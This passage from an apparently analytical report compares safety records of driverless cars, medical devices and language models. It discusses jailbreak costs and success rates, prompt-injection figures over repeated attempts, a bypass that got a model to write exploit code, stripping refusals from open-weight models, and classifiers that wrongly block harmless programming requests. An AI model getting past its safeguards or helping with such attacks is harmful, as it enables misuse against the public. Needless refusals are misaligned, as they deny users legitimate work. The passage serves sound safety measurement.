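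California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then left freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). On the same day, it filed a separate recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic.

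Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the total is now at least eight. A company can evidently have many recalls and very few serious crashes. The regulators also deserve some credit, because California acted on near misses, whereas the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

The freeway incidents also show that many cars in a fleet can fail at once, a risk that average crash rates don't capture. Seven of the 13 cars in the first group entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so many of them can mishandle the same situation. A fleet could have an excellent record for years and then have dozens of crashes in an hour.

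### How Cruise failed

Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, also had good statistics. A study it published in April 2023 found 54% fewer collisions in its first million driverless miles than human drivers had in comparable conditions. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

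Cruise did not clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. It later admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

A million miles of mostly ordinary driving couldn't show how the software would behave with a person under the car. Waymo has now driven 270 times as far, which makes its average much more reliable, but some rare situations must still be missing from its record. Cruise might have survived the software fault if it had been candid. Aviation investigations also depend on companies disclosing what happened. The Cruise case suggests that the threat of losing a permit can lead companies either to be honest or to hide things.

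### News reports compared with mandatory records

Most kinds of AI have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage data, so people often follow their failures through the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for driverless cars. It compared monthly counts of 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports, with California's collision reports. Companies testing driverless cars in California must report every collision within ten days. McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper, so this was partly a test of McGregor's own project.

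From January 2019 to February 2025, the news-based record had at most four incidents a month, while the mandatory record had up to 22 collisions a month. The two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also wanted to know whether news reports could at least reveal the general state of a problem. They defined six phases, including "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated", and used the same rules to assign each month of both records to a phase. The records agreed in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

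(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means that two records agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

The method makes the news look like a somewhat worse source than it is. The news-based record was empty in 54% of months, which the rules put in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The mandatory record was never in that phase, because California had at least one collision every month, so the two records could match in at most 46% of months. Agreement in the remaining months was better but still poor, at about 33%, compared with roughly 21% expected by chance.

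News counts are therefore a bad way to judge whether AI is becoming safer. The number of stories can rise because people use a product more, each use has become more dangerous, or journalists have become more interested. It can also fall when journalists stop reporting a familiar kind of failure. This weakens forecasts such as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's, which relied on a short list of notable failures. The test covered only one technology in one state, and monthly numbers this small are noisy, so yearly counts might work better. But driverless cars get a lot of press coverage, and the news is unlikely to be a more complete record of failures that happen in private, such as most of those involving chatbots.

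Even mandatory records don't always give a clear trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, incidents per million driverless miles fell while the number of incidents stayed about level. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents came from growing use rather than growing danger. They may be right, but a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

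News reports are better for discovering that a kind of failure exists, as with the school-bus report. Abraham and colleagues also learned more from reading the stories than from counting them. From the stories they could identify Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023, which matched important changes in the mandatory record. But they also had the mandatory record, so this was not a blind test.

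They applied the same approach to deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Their estimate of the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The estimate is rough because they had to measure exposure by the popularity of eight free programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also note that deepfake software is harder to withdraw than driverless cars. California could order Waymo off its freeways within days because one company controls all 4,488 cars, but nobody can recall a free program that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

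## Medical devices: software under a safety regulator

Unlike a carmaker, the maker of a medical device that could seriously hurt someone usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States. Many medical devices, including insulin pumps and X-ray scanners, run on software, so their record shows what happens when a regulator checks software before patients depend on it. The checks are usually much less demanding than aircraft certification.

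### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987 among the 11 machines in the United States and Canada. According to the engineering magazine Create Digital, four of the six patients died, one of them from cancer.

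The machine could fire a weak electron beam directly at the patient, or a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. In at least three of the accidents, it fired the strong beam with the target out of the way. Two of these happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. In both, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. One part of the software acted on the correction, but another part did not detect it. The third accident happened because the software skipped a safety check whenever a counter read zero, and the counter returned to zero after 255.

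An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. But it had hardware interlocks, which are separate circuits that stop the beam when the machine is set up wrongly. *The Therac-25 Incidents* credits them with limiting the consequences of the fault. AECL left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Years of safe use of the older machine were therefore weak evidence that AECL's software was safe.

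AECL was slow to connect the accidents. After the first overdose, in Georgia, it told the hospital that the machine couldn't have caused it. After the second, in Ontario, its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure, blamed a small switch and modified the machines. In December 1985 a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a third patient, and Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after later accidents. The Tyler hospital's own physicist finally worked out how to trigger the fault. AECL was still correcting the software when the other fault caused the sixth overdose, again in Yakima. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, no authority ever officially investigated the accidents. An independent investigator who saw all the early reports might have connected them months sooner.

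### Software's share of recalls

Since then, the best evidence on faulty devices has come from recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects a device or removes it from use. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO. In a Class I recall, the device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In a Class II recall, any harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or serious harm is only a remote possibility. In a Class III recall, the device is unlikely to cause harm. *RecallRisk-BERT* (Atalay and Yigit-Sert, 2026) counted 54,165 recall records from 2002 to 2025, of which 7.9% were Class I, 87.5% Class II and 4.6% Class III.

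Software's share of recalls rose for about three decades. Fu's *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* gives the earliest figure below and the one for 1999–2005. The other two are from the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) and *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* by Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2013).

| Period | Share of US device recalls caused by software |
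|---|---|
| 1983–1997 | 6% |
| 1992–1998 | 7.7% |
| 1999–2005 | 11.3% |
| 2006–2011 | 14.7% |

Alemzadeh and colleagues did the most careful of these counts. They merged 13,413 recall records into 5,294 separate recalls, since one fault can produce a record for every model it affects. They then searched the manufacturers' explanations for 461 computer-related words and read the 4,200 possible matches themselves. They found 1,210 recalls for computer failures, including battery and sensor failures. Software caused 64% of these recalls.

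It's unclear whether the share has kept rising. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) puts it at only 9%, but it counts individual records and uses the cause that each manufacturer gave, which was "other" or "under investigation" in a quarter of cases. A rising share also doesn't mean that the software got worse, because there was more of it to fail. According to Fu, more than half of the devices on the American market involved software by 2006.

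Software recalls are usually less serious than others. Only 14 of the roughly 780 software recalls in Alemzadeh and colleagues' data were Class I, the most serious class. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, software design caused 10.9% of all recalls but 4.7% of Class I recalls. But a recall's class can understate the danger. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 66 Class II recalls for computer failures where the manufacturer's own account mentioned possible harm to patients. One involved heart X-ray systems that kept freezing, and someone had reported a death.

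Changing software after its release seems especially risky. The FDA traced 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of those (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the fault in a later change. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found a similar pattern in high-risk devices, where each additional approved modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall.

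### Recalls of devices that use AI

About 6% of the AI devices on the FDA's list have been recalled. Most devices on the list help doctors read medical images. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices on the list to the recall database in November 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 60, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason, in 109 of the recalls, was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

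Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion for similar devices in general. Some of that difference is probably due to many AI devices being too new to have had late recalls. The study's survival analysis handles this better because it follows each device only for as long as it has been on the market. In that analysis, an estimated 3.4% of AI devices are recalled in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The yearly risk falls by roughly half and then by half again. This could be because manufacturers fix the faults, or because the worst devices fail first.

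When an AI device is recalled, the AI may not be what failed. In Chen and colleagues' data, manufacturers blamed software for 46% of AI-device recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributed 75% to software, but its examples include ordinary software failures, such as lost scans and delays in starting hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the AI products that include hardware and 2.1% of those that are purely software.

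The two main studies disagree about how much clinical testing matters. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6–4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall, after a median of 458 days. The raw figures look similar to Lee's:

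| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjustment, most of this difference disappeared. Missing information was associated with a recall risk 1.39 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no effect. For a typical radiology device with hardware, the model predicts a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if the maker reported a study and 4.9% if there was none.

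Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because their model also includes problems that users and manufacturers reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to recalls by letting such problems through, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing. Lee and colleagues adjusted for too little, since they left out whether a device includes hardware. Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but 43 or 60 recalled devices, drawn largely from the same list, are too few to estimate how many.

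Even a reliable link would apply only to recalls, which depend on someone noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. The companies might instead have more recalls because they sell to more hospitals, where more people can find the faults.

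### Approving a device that will change

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, meaning it has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to test the product on patients. Only the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires much stronger evidence.

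Clearance by similarity saves a lot of repeated testing when products are alike. But the Therac machines show how it can mislead, because the same software became far more dangerous once AECL removed the interlocks around it. Two AI products can do the same job but be trained on data from different patients, so one may work well in a hospital where the other fails.

AI also makes it harder to decide when a changed device counts as a new one. A manufacturer normally needs fresh clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model could easily do that. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop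 and test them, and what effect they could have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, but release the new version under the plan only if it detects at least as many strokes as the old one, without more false alarms, on scans not used to train either version. A version that also detected tumours would need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which changes still require a new application.

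This is a sensible answer to the FDA's old finding that most software faults behind recalls came from later changes. It is too early to know whether it works, because the recall studies use data from 2024 or before. The approach also depends on whether the manufacturer can say in advance what will change and which test would reveal a failure. That is feasible for a stroke detector but would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which people ask about almost anything.

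### Cybersecurity duties

For a long time the FDA's system for catching faults was poorly suited to dealing with attackers. Fu describes how researchers showed in 2008 that a radio signal could make an implanted defibrillator trigger a fatal heart rhythm. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* describes how one of its researchers used the FDA's ordinary reporting form in July 2011 to report a software vulnerability in another type of defibrillator. The report took nine months to appear in the agency's database, but attackers can start using a newly published flaw within hours.

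Congress added section 524B to US device law in December 2022. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to sell one must now:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- design the device to be reasonably secure and supply updates, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones;
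- list every software component in the device, including free and off-the-shelf ones.

A list of each device's software components makes it easier to find devices that contain a flawed one, such as Log4j. Since October 2023 the FDA has rejected applications that lack this information, so security is a condition of sale, as it is for cars under the UN rules.

The law applies when a manufacturer submits an application, so its main gap is old equipment, which hospitals often keep for ten years or more. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found vulnerabilities in many kinds of device, including insulin pumps from several manufacturers. Confirmed cases of a hacker injuring a patient through a device are so rare that injury figures can't show whether the law prevents such injuries. The time manufacturers take to fix known flaws would be a better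 early measure.

### Did regulation make devices safer?

Regulation has made faults more visible. Anyone can look up why a manufacturer recalled a device and how dangerous the FDA thought it was, which is more than most commercial software offers. The threat of a compulsory recall may help, although the FDA has used that power only four times and not since 1992. According to GAO, manufacturers made 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020–2024 and found the problem themselves in 96% of them. But the system still relies on manufacturers to report problems honestly. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a company had not reported that its warming blankets were burning patients.

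It is much harder to say whether regulation lowered the harm rate, because nobody counts how often people use medical devices. Reports of injuries and malfunctions are a poor substitute. The FDA received about 1.2 million of them in the six years from 2006 to 2011 and now receives 2–4 million every year. Devices can't plausibly have become ten times as dangerous, so most of the increase must come from more devices and more reporting. Recall totals don't help much either. UL's *Medical device recalls* (2025) counts 1,059 recalls in 2024, and Alemzadeh and colleagues found roughly 1,190 for 2011, but the two counts use different methods. UL also reports that Class I recalls were at a 15-year high.

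The evidence that the FDA keeps dangerous products off the market is mixed. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk devices, which go through the strictest review. Manufacturers later recalled 35% of them, and 72% of the recalls were for causes, such as the design, that predated approval and that the review had missed. But these figures cover only approved devices, so they leave out those that the FDA rejected and those that manufacturers improved or abandoned because they expected the FDA to reject them.

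A comparison with aircraft software is more informative, since both industries write code that can kill people and both have a regulator. Fu quotes a National Academies report that avionics software "appears to have fared well" in avoiding major losses of life, at least compared with fields such as medical devices. Another report found that device makers almost completely neglected to specify what their software must do, which aircraft makers do in detail. Leveson and Turner consider mistakes in such specifications a more common cause of computer-related accidents than the coding errors that made the Therac-25 famous. Fu wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, which also began with a bad specification that had the software rely on a single sensor. Even so, the comparison suggests that it matters a great deal how thoroughly a regulator makes companies design and check their software.

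FDA-style regulation would probably prevent some harm and give AI a better-documented record than commercial software has. The medical device record doesn't justify expecting AI accident rates to fall as steeply as they did in aviation.

### Which AI the regulator covers

Most AI isn't regulated under this system. American law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it for. A program sold to find tumours on scans is therefore a device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't as long as its maker doesn't market it for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The law also exempts software for hospital administration, software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, and some programs that advise doctors and let them check the reasoning. AI for writing code, running a business or controlling a computer has no equivalent premarket review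 in the United States.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres build for their own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (2026) reports his view that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

The FDA is also still deciding how to regulate devices built on generative AI, such as language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to assess their risks before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much damage a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that idea but wants the FDA to exclude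 software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, with little agreement among them.

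## Language-model safeguards under attack

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel almost any picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers then published many defences against these adversarial examples, but most failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke six completely and one partly. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more in 2020. The main defence that survived was training classifiers on altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. Classifiers have slowly become harder to fool, but nobody has solved the problem. On a standard set of small pictures, classifiers trained this way got about 45% right under attack in 2018, and the best got about 74% by 2024. Ordinary classifiers get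 more than 95% right when nobody is attacking.

Defences for language models have done no better in academic tests. Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that none of 12 published defences held against attackers who adapted to them. But AI companies combine several safeguards, which may be stronger together than any one alone. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run separate filters called classifiers on its inputs and outputs, and look for suspicious users afterwards. Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit research group FAR.AI, has worked on such problems for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

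There are no regulatory approval tests to draw on, so the evidence comes from companies and outside testers who attack the models. They study jailbreaks, in which a user gets past the safeguards to obtain forbidden help, and prompt injection.

### What it costs to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has experts pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. In every system whose safeguards they tested, the experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

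Breaking a model's safeguards can take much longer than it used to. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

This comparison covers two models on one of the best-defended topics, so it doesn't establish a general trend. Davies, who leads the AISI team, describes in *State of Jailbreaks* a model that took about five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for other topics. Another 40-fold rise would have brought the seven hours to about 280. Later reported times were much shorter, although they concern hacking and can't be compared directly. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking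 in AI* reported that the team had got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In June, the team partly bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within a few hours of getting access and extended the bypass over two more days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. It estimated how many dollars an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

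| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately held back some attacks, and it warns that passing does not certify a model as secure. AISI's partial success against Fable 5 a month earlier is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

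Cost to attack is a useful measure because it accounts for repeated attempts. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is weak if each one costs a cent, because the attacker can keep trying. Defenders can also compare the cost with what an attacker stands to gain. A $14,000 attack would deter a bored student, but not a government or a successful ransomware gang.

The price doesn't translate easily into a harm rate, though. It covers finding a jailbreak, and whoever finds one can use it repeatedly or share it until the company blocks it. The price can also fall even if the model hasn't changed. For example, better AI tools could cut the cost of the same search from $14,000 to $1,400.

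### How often a single attempt works

The security company Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models for both chemical and biological weapons. The newest results are from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

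Gray Swan also runs public competitions with prizes for breaking models. In the one held in late November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This nearly 40-fold spread, among 24 models available in the same two weeks, is about as large as the improvement AISI measured between its two models.

A model can do well on one safeguard test and poorly on another. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test, but the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because SecureBio measured which requests the model turns down, while FAR.AI measured how hard it is to get past the safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness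 with BioTIER* adds that scores on its test change from day to day, apparently because companies keep adjusting their safeguards.

There is also no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. A forecaster looking for a trend should therefore compare generations of models on the same test, rather than combine a 2025 figure from one group with a 2026 figure from another.

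### What happens after 100 attempts

The calculation for repeated hijacking attempts also applies here. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack success rate for chemical weapons is 1.4% per attempt, so the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%.

We can check the independence assumption against published results for prompt injection, because some include the success rate for both one attempt and many. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, which was controlling a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. The other figures are Anthropic's, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

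| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances every time, sometimes badly, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 can work in 63% of the situations tested and never in the rest. Each attempt in the vulnerable situations must then succeed about 7.5% of the time to give the overall average of 4.7%. Ten attempts would succeed in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or about 34%, of all situations, almost exactly the measured figure. The real pattern is surely messier, and three data points can't rule out other explanations.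 But if something like this is true, further attempts would raise the success rate little above 63%.

This is less comforting if the attacker can choose the target, because someone who knows which situations are vulnerable will attack only those. Within them, the simple formula may be about right. For Opus 4.6, attack success varied greatly with the situation. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model was controlling a computer through its screen, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

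Results vary by attacker as well as by target. In one of Gray Swan's tallies, which covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Skill probably explains much of this difference, but persistence could too. Even if every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, a person who gave up after ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of never succeeding.

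Attempts can also depend on each other. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, so a formula based on the first attempt would underestimate the attacker's later chances. Davies emphasises that attackers have become more sophisticated as defences have improved.

### How bans change the calculation

Banning users after failed attempts could work much as prison did against hijackers. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failed one leads to a ban with probability q. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes a ban and is back where they started. The chance S of ever succeeding with that account is therefore:

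S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

so

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))

With p = 1.4% and q = 5%, S is about 22%, however many attempts the attacker plans to make. That is far below the 76% for 100 attempts without bans. If q is only 1%, S is about 59%.

Bans work well only if it's hard to get another account. An attacker who can open five accounts, with a 22% chance on each, succeeds about 71% of the time. Identity checks, payment records and sharing information about banned users between companies could therefore matter as much as a better classifier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also requires Fable's users to let it keep their data for 30 days, which gives it time to notice patterns that no single request reveals. Outsiders don't know q for any company, so they can't say how much lower the real success rate is than the one in tests.

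Like other checks on users, bans don't stop prompt injection or the misuse of downloaded models.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, notes that the number of attempts also matters. If people made a million harmful attempts a month, a 0.2% success rate would mean 2,000 successes.

### The suspension of Fable 5

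Events in June 2026 show how quickly a company can repair a safeguard and what drawbacks the repair can have. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5 on 9 June. SecurityWeek reported that outside testers, who were offered rewards for breaking the model, had spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

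On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the commerce secretary confirmed (Fortune, 2026), and access returned the next day.

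People disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. On Anthropic's account, the government withdrew a product over a fairly minor near miss. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing the model with weaker ones is the right test, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only gives attackers what they could already get elsewhere.

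Anthropic and other companies are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks based on four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Aviation's accident categories are far more settled. The system for reporting jailbreaks is weak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

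The repair reached every user at once, without an installation delay like Equifax's. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent to leave a margin for error, and it made that margin unusually wide for Fable 5. Customers dislike these blocks. In August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

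A company can always make a model harder to misuse by making it refuse more, so a lower attack success rate isn't enough to show that the company has learned anything. Better handling of both harmful and harmless requests is stronger evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports a wider safety margin with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no critical bypass found. According to xAI, Grok 4.6, the successor to the weakest model in FAR.AI's test, was the only model to score above 50% both at refusing hazardous tasks and at completing routine ones on a biology benchmark by the company LatchBio. LatchBio found no mistaken refusals. But this benchmark doesn't measure the cost of an attack, so Grok 4.6 might still be cheap to break.

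### Learning, or the software record again?

The best evidence for learning is that some companies' newer models do better than their older ones on the same test. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the chance of a successful prompt injection within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. If every generation improved that much, attacks would become rare quite quickly. But OpenAI's figure barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 20.8% to 20.0%, and the other two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Schneier thinks preventing prompt injection in general is impossible but developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases, and both claims seem right so far.

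Models also do not become safer just because they become more capable. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks and found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. FAR.AI similarly found that every weakness in its test belonged to a known class, for which other companies already run defences. These findings are encouraging about what companies can achieve, but they make a forecast depend on companies' incentives to make the effort, and such incentives were weak in commercial software.

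The learning-curve formula can't settle the matter because the exposure is unknown. Nobody has published how many real attackers try to misuse each model, and success rates in tests aren't rates of harm. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram has trained members to use them, but these cases don't show whether attempts at misuse are succeeding more or less often.

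Uneven protection matters much more when attackers can switch models. An attacker who needs only what all four models in FAR.AI's test can provide would pay $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards. Strong protection on the best models still helps against attackers who need abilities that only those models have. It therefore matters whether the less protected models catch up, and Grok 4.6 is at least a hint that they can within months.

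Automation is also a reason to forecast AI safety from the record of software. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Defenders can use such tools to find weaknesses before release, just as software companies use AI to find bugs. Whether the tools help attackers more than defenders probably depends on who can repair the model afterwards.

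Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. AISI found that users can cheaply remove the refusals that developers train into these models and switch off any filters around them. The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore tests open-weight models without outside filters, as a motivated attacker would run them. Early evidence suggests that developers can keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data, but AISI says it's unclear how well this works in practice.

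AISI's report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stays about that size, safeguards on a closed model mostly delay attackers until they can get the same abilities from a model without safeguards. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and defenders can use it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new biological threats. Attacks on the best closed models could therefore succeed less and less often while misuse of a given capability continues through open ones.

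## Chatbots and general AI use: incidents per use

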